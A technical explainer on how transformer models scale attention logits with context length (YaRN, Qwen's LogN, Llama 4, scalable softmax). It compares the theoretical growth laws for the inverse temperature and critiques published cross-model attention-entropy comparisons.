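The usual implementation computes the rotary tables once, for a fixed s, and uses them for every input. With s = 4, a 200-token prompt therefore gets the same 1.30 multiplier as one that fills the extended window.

In the four-key head from the first section, the scaling changes the logits from 2, 1, 0 and 0 to 2.59, 1.30, 0 and 0. The first key's weight rises from 61% to 70%, and the entropy falls from 1.05 to 0.87 nats, even though the text length is unchanged. YaRN also changes the scores by altering the rotation angles, so comparing a model with and without YaRN measures both effects together at any length.

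Peng and colleagues warn that a fixed s may make a model worse on texts shorter than its original window. Their alternative, dynamic scaling, recalculates s at every step as

s = max(1, current length / original window).

For a model with an original window of 32K, the multiplier stays at 1 up to 32K tokens, so short prompts run exactly as they did before the extension. The multiplier reaches 1.30 at 128K.

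Dynamic scaling makes generation harder to implement. To save computation, software stores the keys of earlier tokens and reuses them for each new token. But when s rises, the correct angle and length change for the old keys too. A program that stores keys after rotation would combine a new query with keys computed for several values of s. Peng and colleagues advise storing the keys before rotation and rotating them each time they are used.

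*Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) kept YaRN's altered angles at s = 4 but cancelled its attention factor in tests on 512K-token prompts. A 4-billion-parameter model did better without the factor, both with ordinary attention and with a method that skips most of the keys. Qwen3.5-2B, with ordinary attention, also did best without it.

The researchers picked this setting by its average score on five tasks and used it for a 35-billion-parameter model without repeating the comparison on that model, so the result may not hold generally. Still, the result counts against the suggestion that YaRN's rule is universal. The rule came from the LLaMA models of 2023, and newer models differ from them in several ways that affect the logits, including QK-norm and partial rotation.

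The attention factor setting in the same experiment can be confusing because the program that ran the model multiplies the user's value by its own built-in factor of 0.1 ln s + 1. A setting of 1 therefore leaves YaRN's full factor in place. Cancelling that factor at s = 4 required a setting of 1/1.139, or 0.878.

Removing the factor is not always correct, because a model fine-tuned with YaRN switched on has adapted to the larger logits in both short and long texts. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) notes that frameworks use different names for YaRN's settings, and advises matching them to the configuration used in training.

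### Llama 4 scales only some of its layers

Meta's Llama 4 alternates between layers that use RoPE and layers with no positional encoding at all, often called NoPE layers. Its length factor acts only in the NoPE layers. Google's *Source code for maxtext.layers.attentions*, from the MaxText library, multiplies each query there by

1 + 0.1 · ln(floor((p + 1) / 8,192) + 1),

where p is the query's position, counted from zero, and "floor" rounds down to a whole number. The keys keep their length, so the factor reaches the logit once and is not squared.

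Rounding down makes the factor rise in steps. It is exactly 1 for the first 8,191 tokens, 1.069 from the 8,192nd and 1.110 from the 16,384th, with each step smaller than the last. The same factor applies to all the keys available to a given query, but it can differ between queries in the same prompt.

In the RoPE layers, Google's code also rotates queries and keys, then normalises them before computing the scores. This normalisation would cancel YaRN's factor if it were added to Llama 4's rotary tables. The NoPE layers have no QK-norm, so the context-length factor multiplies whatever query magnitude the model has learned.

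*The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of Meta's public material, describes the factor as an adjustment made at inference to help the smaller model, Scout, handle texts longer than those it trained on. The formula gives a factor of 1.35 at Scout's training context of 256K tokens and about 1.71 at 10 million tokens, the maximum Meta gives for the model.

If Meta added the factor only at inference, then Scout's weights never adapted to it, and the factor sharpens attention even at lengths within the training window. When the setting is on, MaxText also applies the factor during training, so anyone who fine-tunes Llama 4 this way trains the weights with the factor in place.

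The temperature_tuning setting is off by default in MaxText's attention layer, which is reasonable for code that many model families share, but Llama 4's configuration has to turn it on. Without it, logits in the NoPE layers would be 22% too small at 128K tokens. A quick test with prompts shorter than 8,192 tokens would not reveal the mistake, because the setting has no effect at those lengths, whereas an error in YaRN's setting would show up at every length.

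### Scalable softmax learns its strength

Qwen's formula and Llama 4's have fixed constants. Nakanishi's scalable softmax instead multiplies the logits by

s · ln n,

where n is the number of keys the query can see and s is a learned number, separate for each head in each layer. (This s has nothing to do with YaRN's extension ratio.) Equivalently, the softmax raises n, instead of the constant e, to the power of s times the logit. Software can implement it by multiplying the query by s · ln n, which leaves the rest of the attention code as it was. In Nakanishi's test model, with 12 layers of 12 heads and 162 million parameters, the method added 144 parameters.

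Nakanishi trained some models with scalable softmax from the start and converted others later, which shows how much the timing matters. He trained all the models on sequences of 1,024 tokens and tested them on texts of up to 20,000. For the test, he also changed RoPE's rotation speeds without further training.

| When scalable softmax replaced the ordinary softmax | Result on texts of up to 20,000 tokens |
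|---|---|
| At the start of training | Loss stayed low up to about 10 times the training length |
| For the last 25,000 of 200,000 training steps | Close to the model trained with it from the start |
| After training had finished | Struggled at short contexts |

For the converted models, Nakanishi started s at 0.168, which makes the multiplier average 1 over the training lengths but leaves it far from 1 at some of them. A query with 10 keys gets a multiplier of 0.168 · ln 10, or 0.39, so its attention is much flatter than what the model was originally trained with. This probably explains the trouble with short contexts. Qwen's formula avoids it by keeping the multiplier at 1 or above.

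HypeNet, a language model that mixes ordinary attention with linear attention, which needs less compute, also adapts this idea. It multiplies the logits at position t by logₐ(t + a), which is 1 at the first position and rises from there. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) compared this factor with a constant multiplier of 1.5 and with no length factor, testing whether the model could find a fact hidden in a long text. On texts longer than those it had trained on, the model did poorly without a factor, moderately better with the constant, and best with the factor that grows with position.

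TabICLv2, a transformer for tabular data, has the most flexible scaling. Qu and colleagues multiply each component of the query by two learned quantities. One is the output of a small neural network that takes ln n as input, where n is the number of rows the model learns from. The other depends on the query and lies between 0 and 2. Because the multiplier can differ between components, it can change how the keys rank as well as how sharp the attention is.

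Qu and colleagues trained the model with this factor. The factor applies when the model summarises each column and when it compares new rows with known ones, but not when it combines the columns of a single row. Since n is the size of the table, it is the same for every query in that table, regardless of the query's position.

### Beam's factor starts at the first token

Beam is a language model with 501 billion parameters and a window of 1M tokens, which the company Reflection released in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cites Nakanishi's method but replaces the formula, for the sake of stability, with

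(1 + p / 2,048)^0.1,

where p is the query's position. The report describes this as part of the architecture used in pretraining. The exponent and the constant 2,048 are the same for the whole model.

The formula is closely related to Llama 4's. If x stands for p / 2,048, then (1 + x)^0.1 equals exp(0.1 · ln(1 + x)), which is approximately 1 + 0.1 · ln(1 + x) when 0.1 · ln(1 + x) is small. This approximation is Llama 4's formula without the rounding and with 2,048 in place of 8,192. Beam's factor therefore rises sooner, and is already 1.07 at position 2,048, where Llama 4's is still 1. It also grows faster at long context lengths, because the exact value increasingly exceeds the approximation.

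Beam also uses QK-norm. Reflection considered removing the learned gains, which would have strictly bounded the logits, but kept them because the model handled long texts less well without them. The size of the logits therefore depends on both the gains and the length factor.

The choice of which layers use the factor matters more in Beam than in most models. Five of every six layers are local, using RoPE and attending only to the latest 512 tokens, while the sixth attends to the whole text and has no positional encoding. The technical report says that the factor scales each query's logits according to its position, and doesn't limit this to the global layers. In a local layer, the number of competing keys stops growing after 512 tokens. If the factor applies there too, attention at position 128K is still 1.52 times as sharp as at the first token, unless training has adjusted the queries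 and keys to compensate.

### The multipliers side by side

The table gives the multiplier on the last token's logits at each text length. The rows for fixed YaRN assume a window extended from 32K to 128K (s = 4) or from 4K to 128K (s = 32), and the row for dynamic YaRN starts from 32K. The row for scalable softmax uses Nakanishi's starting value of s, 0.168, which training would change.

| Method | 4K | 32K | 128K | 1M | Growth from 4K to 128K |
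|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's LogN, training length 8,192 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.54 | 1.31 |
| YaRN, fixed s = 4 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 | Beyond the window | 1.00 |
| YaRN, fixed s = 32 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.81 | Beyond the window | 1.00 |
| YaRN, dynamic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.81 | 1.30 |
| Llama 4, NoPE layers | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.28 | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Beam | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.52 | 1.87 | 1.36 |
| Scalable softmax, s = 0.168 | 1.40 | 1.75 | 1.98 | 2.33 | 1.42 |

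The figures for Qwen at 128K and 1M only extend the formula, since the 2023 models were not built for texts of that length.

For a model trained with its factor, the last column is the most informative, because the weights can absorb a constant multiplier but not growth with length. Beam's factor of 1.12 at 4K therefore does not mean that its attention is sharper there than Llama 4's. In scalable softmax, the factor at 131,072 tokens is 1.42 times the factor at 4,096 for any learned s, because s multiplies the logarithm of the length at both and cancels in the ratio.

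When someone adds the factor to an already trained model, its size matters as well as its growth rate, because the weights were trained with a multiplier of 1. YaRN changes attention on short texts the most, while LogN and Llama 4's formula leave it unchanged. Theoretical and experimental results differ on which growth rate suits attention best.

### Models whose factor has to be looked up

The name of a context-extension method does not always determine the multiplier. LongRoPE, which Microsoft used for the long-context versions of its Phi-3 models, searches for a separate slowdown factor, between 1 and s, for each pair of rotated components. It can also leave the first tokens of a text at their original angles. *Position Encoding in Transformers* reports that the method reached a window of 2,048K tokens and used a second set of slowdown factors to restore performance on short texts.

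LongRoPE's search changes only rotation angles, so it does not rescale the attention logits. A model's code can still add an attention factor, as YaRN does, so Phi-3's multiplier has to be taken from its own configuration and code.

A long context window is not a reliable sign that a model changes its attention scale with length. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of Mistral models that handle up to 256K tokens, but a model could have that window with a factor that grows with position, a constant factor, or no factor. Some accounts list xAI's Grok 2 as using scalable softmax, but that label doesn't specify the position at which the factor starts or whether its strength is learned, and the multiplier depends on both.

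Working out how much YaRN changes a model's attention scale requires knowing the extension ratio and where the software applies the scaling factor. Google's MaxText has a separate setting for YaRN's attention scaling, so the altered rotary angles alone are not proof of larger logits. Where the factor is applied matters especially for DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which rotates only part of each query and key. A factor in the rotary tables would affect only that part's contribution to the score, whereas the same factor in the scaling constant would affect the whole score. The extension ratio and the factor's location also need to be checked for OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

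For a factor that grows with position, the configuration should give the length at which growth begins, the rate of growth, and the layers that use the factor. Confirming these values requires a prompt well past the starting length and effective logits from a layer that uses the factor.

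## What growth with context length do theory and experiments support?

Neither theory nor experiment supports one growth law for every model, because how fast the inverse temperature should grow depends on how a model's attention scores change as the text gets longer. The main candidates are sqrt(ln n), ln n and (ln n)², where n is the number of keys. In the most direct measurements, a Qwen model did best with (ln n) raised to a power of 2 to 2.5, while a small GPT learned a power of about 0.4 to 0.5.

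### Why a fixed scale spreads attention

At a fixed scale, each added key enlarges the softmax denominator and reduces the weight of the other keys. If the highest and lowest of n logits differ by R, no key can receive more than e^R/n of the weight.

A higher inverse temperature increases R and so raises this limit, but how fast the inverse temperature has to rise depends on the scores. The table compares two heads as the number of keys grows from 4,096 to 1,048,576. The first has Gaussian logits with a standard deviation of 2. In the second, one key's logit is 8.32 higher than all the others, which gives that key half the weight at 4,096 keys. Every multiplier starts at 1.

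| Growth of the inverse temperature | Multiplier at 1,048,576 keys | Gaussian head: share of maximum entropy | Head with one leading key: that key's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 4,096 keys | 1.00 | 76% | 50% |
| None | 1.00 | 86% | 0.4% |
| sqrt(ln n) | 1.29 | 76% | 4% |
| ln n | 1.67 | 60% | 50% |
| (ln n)² | 2.78 | Past the freezing point | 99.99% |

The square-root law keeps the first head as it was, and ln n does the same for the second. Under (ln n)², both heads eventually put nearly all their weight on very few keys. The entropies come from the Gaussian approximation, which is rough in the ln n row.

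### Gaussian scores: sqrt(ln n)

When scores are Gaussian, a longer text has more competing keys, but the top logit also rises further above the average, so part of the sharpening happens without any change of scale. The rest requires a larger beta. In the entropy formula H ≈ ln n − (beta · s)²/2, where n is the number of keys and s is the standard deviation of the scores, the second term grows in proportion to the first only if beta grows as sqrt(ln n) for a fixed s.

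Giorlandino and Goldt derived the same rate from the random energy model while looking for initial weights that let deep transformers train. If the scale is too small, the token vectors all become alike (rank collapse). If it is too large, attention freezes onto a few keys. The scale at the boundary between the two grows as sqrt(ln n). Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, point out that this derivation uses the replica method, a heuristic from statistical physics. They also object that Gaussian scores make the similarity between tokens random, whereas in real attention, tokens attend to particular earlier tokens.

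Anson and colleagues start from a different requirement. They want the tokens 10 to 100 places back to receive about as much total attention as those 100 to 1,000 places back, and so on for each tenfold range. They also want attention to be more selective in the distant ranges. For Gaussian logits with a standard deviation of 1, they meet the first requirement by multiplying the logit of a key t tokens back by

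sqrt(1 + 2 ln(1 + t/10))

and then subtracting 2 ln(1 + t/10). The multiplier is 1.5 at a distance of 10 tokens, 3.2 at 1,000 and 4.4 at 100,000. After the subtraction, a key's average unnormalised weight falls roughly in proportion to its distance. A range with ten times as many tokens therefore gets the same total.

The t in this formula is the distance to the key, not the length of the context, so a token 100 places back gets the same multiplier in a text of 4,000 tokens as in one of 64,000. The multiplier also differs between keys of the same query, so it can change their ranking, which a change of temperature cannot do.

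The method worked well in small models. Anson and colleagues trained models with 162 million parameters on 2.4 billion tokens, using texts of about 4,000 tokens, and measured the loss on longer texts. In the table, p-RoPE is a version of RoPE without the slowest rotations. ALiBi is an older method that subtracts a penalty proportional to distance and does not change the temperature.

| Method | Loss at 4K | Loss at 16K | Loss at 64K |
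|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, no length factor | 3.261 | 3.936 | 5.260 |
| RoPE with ln n | 3.260 | 3.273 | 3.378 |
| p-RoPE with ln n | 3.256 | 3.262 | 3.317 |
| ALiBi | 3.281 | 3.272 | 3.270 |
| p-RoPE with the scale-invariant method | 3.244 | 3.235 | 3.247 |

Adding either length factor made far more difference than the choice between them. The scale-invariant method's small advantage over ln n does not establish the square-root law, because the method also penalises distance. ALiBi, which has only a distance penalty, also beat ln n at 64K.

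But a distance penalty alone was not enough to retrieve facts. After fine-tuning on a task that hides three facts in a long text, ALiBi retrieved 0.3% of them at 64K, p-RoPE with ln n retrieved 93.9%, and the scale-invariant method retrieved 96.9%. The scale-invariant method still had the lowest loss in a model with 304 million parameters, the largest that Anson and colleagues trained.

Research notes from November 2025 come closer to testing the growth law itself. The models had about 150 million parameters and were trained on about a billion tokens with contexts of up to 2K or 4K, then tested on contexts of up to 32K or 64K. Multiplying the logits by sqrt(2 ln n) gave a slightly lower loss than multiplying by ln n with the same number of learned parameters, but performance on longer texts was nearly equal. The learned multiplier settled at around half the Gaussian theory's critical value,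 so attention was broader than it would be at that value. At this model size, the evidence slightly favours the square root.

### Equally correlated tokens: ln n

Chen and colleagues analyse a model with deterministic scores. Every token vector has length 1 after normalisation, and every pair of different tokens has the same dot product, rho, between 0 and 1. The query, key and value matrices are identity matrices, so a token's score is 1 with itself and rho with every other token. The head multiplies these scores by beta = gamma · ln n, where gamma is a constant.

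Since exp(gamma · ln n) is n^gamma, a token gives itself a weight proportional to n^gamma. The other n − 1 tokens together get (n − 1) · n^(gamma · rho). For large n the two are equal when

gamma = 1/(1 − rho).

Below the critical gamma, each token spreads nearly all its attention weight equally over the other tokens, so every token's output is the same average and all the tokens collapse to a single direction. Above it, each token attends only to itself, and the layer returns its input unchanged. With rho = 0.5, the critical gamma is 2. The next table shows this for 4,096 tokens without the residual connection, which adds a layer's input back to its output.

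| gamma | beta | Weight on the token itself | Cosine between two tokens after the layer (0.5 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 1.5% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 16.6 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 25.0 | 98.5% | 0.51 |

A residual connection makes the collapse less severe but does not change the critical gamma. Chen and colleagues also prove that, in training, the gradients through attention vanish as n grows if gamma is below this critical value and keep their size if it is above.

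Exactly equal dot products are unrealistic, and they require vectors with at least as many components as there are tokens. The paper therefore also considers dot products that vary between two limits, which widens the sharp boundary into a band. Under a further assumption about how the tokens cluster, attention inside that band settles on a small group of relevant tokens, as it should in a useful head. The band's position still scales as ln n, because the gap between a token's top score and the rest stays about the same size as the text gets longer. The numerical tests used synthetic vectors and a single attention layer, not a trained language model.

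The theorem fits Qwen's scaling better than YaRN's, although the paper presents it as a justification for both. The paper's table lists YaRN's growth as (ln n)², and in this model any growth faster than ln n eventually leaves each token attending only to itself.

### YaRN's doubled factor: (ln n)²

YaRN multiplies both the query and the key by 0.1 ln s + 1, where s is the extension ratio, so attention scores are multiplied by the square of this factor. Peng and colleagues fitted this rule to measurements rather than deriving it from a model of attention scores. Hayase and Karakida later worked out the rule's growth rate.

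If n₀ is the original window and the new window is n, the multiplier on the logits can be rewritten as

0.01 · (ln n + 10 − ln n₀)².

For an original window of about 22,000 tokens, ln n₀ is 10 and the multiplier is exactly proportional to (ln n)². For other windows, the match is approximate. For example, extending a 4K window to 128K gives a multiplier of 1.81, whereas an exact (ln n)² law would give 2.01. The growth appears only when s varies with text length, or in comparisons between models extended by different amounts.

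### Counting the competitors

Hayase and Karakida explain the three laws using N(t), the number of keys whose logits are within t of the top logit. The critical inverse temperature is the largest value of ln N(t)/t.

A key whose score is t below the top key's gets e^(−beta · t) times the top key's weight. The N(t) keys within that gap therefore have a combined weight of at least N(t) · e^(−beta · t) times the top key's. If beta is well below ln N(t)/t, this multiple is large, and the top key gets only a small share of the attention.

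The same argument also shows that when beta is above the critical value, the top key's weight is at least 1 − (critical value / beta). The top key therefore gets at least half of the attention at twice the critical value, and at least 90% at ten times. Neither bound requires the scores to be Gaussian, independent or random. The method fails only when two keys tie exactly for first place, because no temperature can give one more weight than the other.

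As an example, take 1,000 keys whose logits fall into four groups.

| Gap from the top logit, t | Keys at this gap | N(t) | ln N(t)/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Not defined |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 95 | 100 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 900 | 1,000 | 0.77 |

The critical inverse temperature is the largest ratio, 0.92, which comes from the 95 keys at a gap of 5. The attention weights change quickly around this value.

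| Inverse temperature | Top key | 4 keys at gap 2 | 95 keys at gap 5 | 900 keys at gap 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46, half the critical value | 4% | 6% | 36% | 54% |
| 0.92 | 36% | 23% | 34% | 8% |
| 1.84, twice the critical value | 90% | 9% | 1% | Under 0.01% |

When a text gets longer, the content of the added text can matter more than its length. Filler at a gap of 9 leaves the critical value unchanged until N(9) reaches about 4,000, four times the original total. But a single new key at a gap of 0.5 raises the critical value to at least ln 2/0.5, or about 1.39.

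The three growth laws follow from three ways the gaps can change. In the simplest case, one key has the highest score and all the others score lower by the same gap, so the critical value for n keys is ln n divided by the gap. The table starts from a gap of 8.32 at 4,096 keys, where the critical value is 1.

| As the text grows, the gap | Gap at 1,048,576 keys | Critical value at 1,048,576 keys | Growth law |
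|---|---|---|---|
| Widens as sqrt(ln n) | 10.74 | 1.29 | sqrt(ln n) |
| Stays the same | 8.32 | 1.67 | ln n |
| Narrows as 1/ln n | 4.99 | 2.78 | (ln n)² |

Gaussian scores follow the first pattern because the gap between the top score and the average grows as sqrt(ln n). The gaps vary from key to key, and keys with scores closer to the top roughly double the critical value, but they don't change its growth rate. Equally correlated tokens follow the second pattern, with a constant gap of 1 − rho.

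YaRN's exponent would be right under the third pattern, in which competitors' scores move closer to the top score as texts get longer. That could happen if longer texts contain more near-matches for a head's query. Hayase and Karakida take the scores as given and don't derive this crowding from a model's architecture or the statistics of language. They leave the origin of the scores as an open problem.

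### Two models, two exponents

Hayase and Karakida tested the exponent by running Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than its 8,192-token training window. Beyond that length, they multiplied each token's logits by (ln n / ln 8,192) raised to a chosen power. A power of 1 gives Qwen's own LogN rule, and a power of 0 switches the factor off. They tried powers in steps of 0.5 on up to 20 books and 20 mathematics and science papers, and scored predictions only in the second half of each window.

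| Window | Best power, books and papers alike | Multiplier on the last token at the best power | Multiplier under Qwen's own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 2.5 | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| 32,768 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.15 |

Qwen's rule was therefore too weak at both lengths. The shape of the growth is less clear, because ln n rises by only 8% from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens and by 15% from 8,192 to 32,768, so very different curves can give almost the same multipliers. For example, YaRN's formula gives 1.14 at 16,384 tokens and 1.30 at 32,768. The best power also fell as the window doubled, but under a fixed law of (ln n)^2.5 it would have stayed the same.

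In the second experiment, Hayase and Karakida made the scale learnable. They trained a GPT with 124 million parameters from scratch on texts of 1,024 tokens, with one learned multiplier for each position. All layers and heads shared these multipliers, but each head could also rescale and shift them. Nakanishi had used the same kind of test to motivate scalable softmax, and had fitted the learned values with a multiple of ln n plus a constant.

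When Hayase and Karakida left out the constant and fitted a power of ln n from position 64 onwards, the best power was 0.4 to 0.5 on both of their training datasets. This conflicts less than it seems to with the fit that includes a constant, because a logarithm plus a constant can look like the square root of a logarithm. Between 64 and 1,024 tokens, (ln n)^0.45 and ln n + 6.6 both rise by 26%, and if they are scaled to match at 64 tokens, they stay within 1% of each other.

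The fitted power also depends on where the fit starts. Moving the start from position 10 to position 200 raised the power from 0.31 to 0.48 on one dataset and from 0.38 to 0.62 on the other. Because each head could shift the shared values by its own constant, the power describes the shared curve, not the exact growth in any one head.

Hayase and Karakida then estimated the exponents a second way, from the attention scores alone. They computed the critical value for many queries at several context lengths and measured how fast it grew. The GPT rows below are for the end of training. Their powers come from a fit to six positions, which gives slightly lower values than the fit to every position.

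| Model and text | Best or learned power | Power estimated from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, books, 16,384 tokens | 2.5 | 2.31 |
| Qwen, books, 32,768 tokens | 2.0 | 1.76 |
| Qwen, papers, 16,384 tokens | 2.5 | 2.33 |
| Qwen, papers, 32,768 tokens | 2.0 | 1.74 |
| GPT trained on SlimPajama | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| GPT trained on OpenWebText | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The agreement between the two columns is the best evidence for the counting theory, because they come from different measurements. The estimates for Qwen fall within 0.3 of the best power, and in every row both numbers are on the same side of 1.

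### Why the two exponents differ

The immediate cause is how fast the leading keys get closer together. The gap that determines the critical value shrank roughly as (ln n)^−2.3 to (ln n)^−3.0 in Qwen, but only as (ln n)^−0.4 to (ln n)^−0.7 in the GPT. The number of keys within that gap fell in Qwen, which offset part of the effect, but hardly changed in the GPT.

In both models, a few keys with logits near the top determine the critical value. The other keys, on which the simple argument about a growing denominator relies, do not affect it. For a typical query in Qwen at 32,768 tokens, about four keys lie within 0.33 of the top logit, which gives a critical value of 4.2. For a typical query in the GPT at 1,024 tokens, about six keys lie within 1.09 of the top logit, which gives a critical value of 1.6.

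It is harder to explain why the keys crowd together faster in Qwen, because the experiments differ in several ways. Qwen ran beyond its training length with fixed weights, and with RoPE's rotation speeds altered to fit each window. The GPT stayed within its training length and learned its queries and keys together with the multipliers. Any sharpening it learned in the queries and keys would reduce the growth needed in the multipliers. Running the Qwen sweep on a model trained at 32,768 tokens would help separate these explanations.

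Neither exponent can be safely extrapolated to much longer texts. Qwen's measured exponent reflects both a rapidly shrinking gap and a falling number of close competitors, which cannot drop below two. The GPT results come from one training run per dataset, on texts of at most 1,024 tokens. The theory describes how the scale should grow, but not its starting value. The typical Qwen query has a critical value of 4.2, far above the ordinary multiplier of 1 to 1.3.

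### Random keys: a power of n

*Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives a fourth law, in which the critical inverse temperature grows as n^(2/(d − 1)), a power of n rather than of ln n. The derivation fixes one query and draws the keys at random from a sphere in d dimensions.

The argument again relies on counting close competitors. At inverse temperature beta, only keys whose scores are within about 1/beta of a perfect match get comparable weight. On the sphere, these keys lie in a patch of radius about 1/sqrt(beta) around the query. The number of keys in the patch is proportional to n · beta^(−(d − 1)/2), so it stays constant if beta grows as n^(2/(d − 1)).

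Bruno and colleagues prove that above the critical rate, the nearest key takes all the weight. At the critical rate, a few of the nearest keys share it in random proportions. Below the critical rate, no single key keeps a noticeable share, but attention can still be useful because, as long as beta keeps growing, the head averages the keys near the query and gives distant ones almost no weight. By contrast, falling below the critical scale causes collapse in the model of equally correlated tokens, because no token has any neighbours closer than the rest.

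In high dimensions, a power of n grows more slowly than a power of log n over practical context lengths, although it eventually grows faster. From 4,096 to 131,072 keys, the multiplier grows as follows:

| Law | Growth from 4,096 to 131,072 keys |
|---|---|
| sqrt(ln n) | 1.19 |
| ln n | 1.42 |
| (ln n)² | 2.01 |
| Random keys, d = 5 | 5.66 |
| Random keys, d = 21 | 1.41 |
| Random keys, d = 128 | 1.06 |

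The last row should not be taken literally, because the theorem assumes so many keys that some lie very close to the query. Among 4,096 random directions in 128 dimensions, the one closest to the query has a cosine of only about 0.3 with it, and the dot products still look nearly Gaussian, so the square-root law is the better approximation there. The new law matters more if a head's keys occupy only a few dimensions, because d then stands for that smaller number. The paper's numerical checks used simulated keys in three and five dimensions, so the number of dimensions that count in a trained head is still unknown.

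Bruno and colleagues regard the competing laws as compatible because each follows from a different arrangement of scores. Hayase and Karakida reach the same conclusion.

### Families that fixed the law in advance

The first Qwen models, Llama 4 and Beam each use a single formula chosen beforehand. Qwen's grows as ln n beyond the training window, and Llama 4's approaches a multiple of ln n in long texts. Beam's is the position raised to the power 0.1. This exponent equals the critical rate for random keys in 21 dimensions, although Reflection did not give this as a reason for choosing it.

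A wrong choice does the most harm when developers add the factor after training, because nothing then corrects a factor that grows too slowly or too fast. In the clearest case, Qwen-7B-Chat's own rule gave a multiplier below the best one at two and four times its training length. Replacing ln n with (ln n)² everywhere would not solve the problem, because a rule that suits one generation of a family can be wrong for another. The newer Qwen3.5-2B, for example, did better on 512K-token prompts without YaRN's factor.

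When a model trains with a given attention scaling factor, the choice of factor matters less within the training length, because the queries and keys can adapt to it. Beyond that length, the formula alone determines how the factor grows, and errors in the formula become noticeable.

Using one growth law for a whole model is also a compromise between heads. A head with a short local window needs no further growth in its scaling factor once the window is full. A head with an attention sink may need growth close to ln n to keep the sink's share steady, if the sink's lead stays constant. Scalable softmax lets the strength of the scaling differ between heads, but the factor still grows as ln n in all of them.

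Developers can check a formula before adopting it by counting competitors in a model's own scores at several text lengths. They have to keep the RoPE settings fixed across lengths, because Hayase and Karakida found that mixing settings biases the estimated growth. They should also use the kind of text the model will handle, since a few near-matches can change the critical value more than thousands of irrelevant tokens do.

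## Do published comparisons between model families account for the scale?

Four studies from 2026 measure attention entropy in more than one model family, and none discusses the attention scaling factor. The omission does little harm, because almost all of the models use 1/sqrt(d) and their weights adapted to it in training. Differences in text length and in how each study computes entropy distort the comparisons more. Omitting the scaling factor does cause errors when software runs a model that was trained with it, as happened with some GPT-2 models in Hugging Face's Transformers library.

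### Four small models on TruthfulQA

In *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026) compared four chat models on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. At each generation step, they computed the entropy of the newest token's attention in every head, then averaged over heads and layers. Gemma's attention was the most diffuse, with an average entropy of 2.402 nats. They attributed the differences between models to architecture.

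The table adds each model's scaling factor and whether it uses QK-norm, neither of which the paper mentions. The last column gives the entropy divided by its maximum, ln n, averaged over the answer, where n is the number of tokens the model can attend to.

| Model | Scaling factor | QK-norm | Tokens in prompt + answer | Attention entropy (nats) | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1/8 | No | 46 + 360 | 1.809 | 34% |
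| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1/11.3 | No | 16 + 26 | 1.896 | 57% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1/11.3 | Yes | 23 + 431 | 1.966 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1/16 | Yes | 19 + 133 | 2.402 | 56% |

The comparison could reasonably leave out the scaling factor. All four factors are 1/sqrt(d), for head dimensions between 64 and 256, and each model was trained with its own. Doubling Gemma's logits to match Llama's factor of 1/8 would describe a model that nobody trained. Entropy does rise down the table as the factor falls, but that doesn't show that the factor causes Gemma's diffuse attention.

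The number of tokens is a bigger problem. The paper describes DeepSeek's attention as narrow and very stable, but DeepSeek's answer was only 26 tokens long, so it never had many tokens to attend to. As a share of the maximum, its attention was as diffuse as Gemma's. (The text also calls DeepSeek's entropy the lowest of the four, although the paper's own figures put Llama's lower.)

Adeseye and colleagues also give entropies for the first and last fifth of generation, which can be compared at similar lengths without correction. The numbers of keys below are calculated from the prompt and answer lengths.

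| Model | Keys in the first fifth | Entropy | Keys in the last fifth | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82 | 1.453 | 370 | 2.119 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 19 | 1.766 | 39 | 2.050 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 66 | 1.533 | 411 | 2.248 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 32 | 2.053 | 139 | 2.621 |

Entropy is almost the same for DeepSeek with about 39 keys (2.050 nats) and Gemma with about 32 (2.053 nats). Most of the half-nat gap between their overall averages therefore comes from Gemma's longer answer. In all four models, entropy rose by roughly 0.4 nats for each increase of 1 in ln n. The paper suggests that attention spreads late in an answer because there is more context to draw on, but it ranks the models without adjusting for this.

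Some of the difference between models remains. Llama and Qwen3 had lower entropy with 66 to 82 keys than Gemma had with 32. Scaling doesn't explain this split, since Qwen3 and DeepSeek have the same factor but DeepSeek is in the higher-entropy group with Gemma. QK-norm doesn't explain it either, because each group has one model with it and one without. Gemma's local layers attend to the latest 512 tokens, but its text was shorter than that, so the window had no effect. Attention sinks could be responsible, but the study did not measure them separately.

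The label "DeepSeek" is also misleading. DeepSeek made this model by fine-tuning a Qwen 2.5 model on the outputs of its larger R1 model, so two of the four "architectures" are successive Qwen designs.

The sample may also be much smaller than TruthfulQA's 790 questions. The paper reports the peak size of each model's key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and grows by a fixed amount per token. At 32 bits per number, the four peaks correspond to exactly 406, 42, 454 and 152 tokens, matching the sums of the prompt and answer lengths in the first table. A maximum or an average over hundreds of questions would be unlikely to match so exactly. If the attention figures come from one question per model, some of the differences may be due to chance.

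Adeseye and colleagues warn that one of their other measures, the length of the models' internal vectors, cannot be compared across architectures. It averages 13 in Llama and 6,420 in Gemma. They should have given a similar warning about the number of keys for their entropy figures.

### Hard problems and diffuse attention

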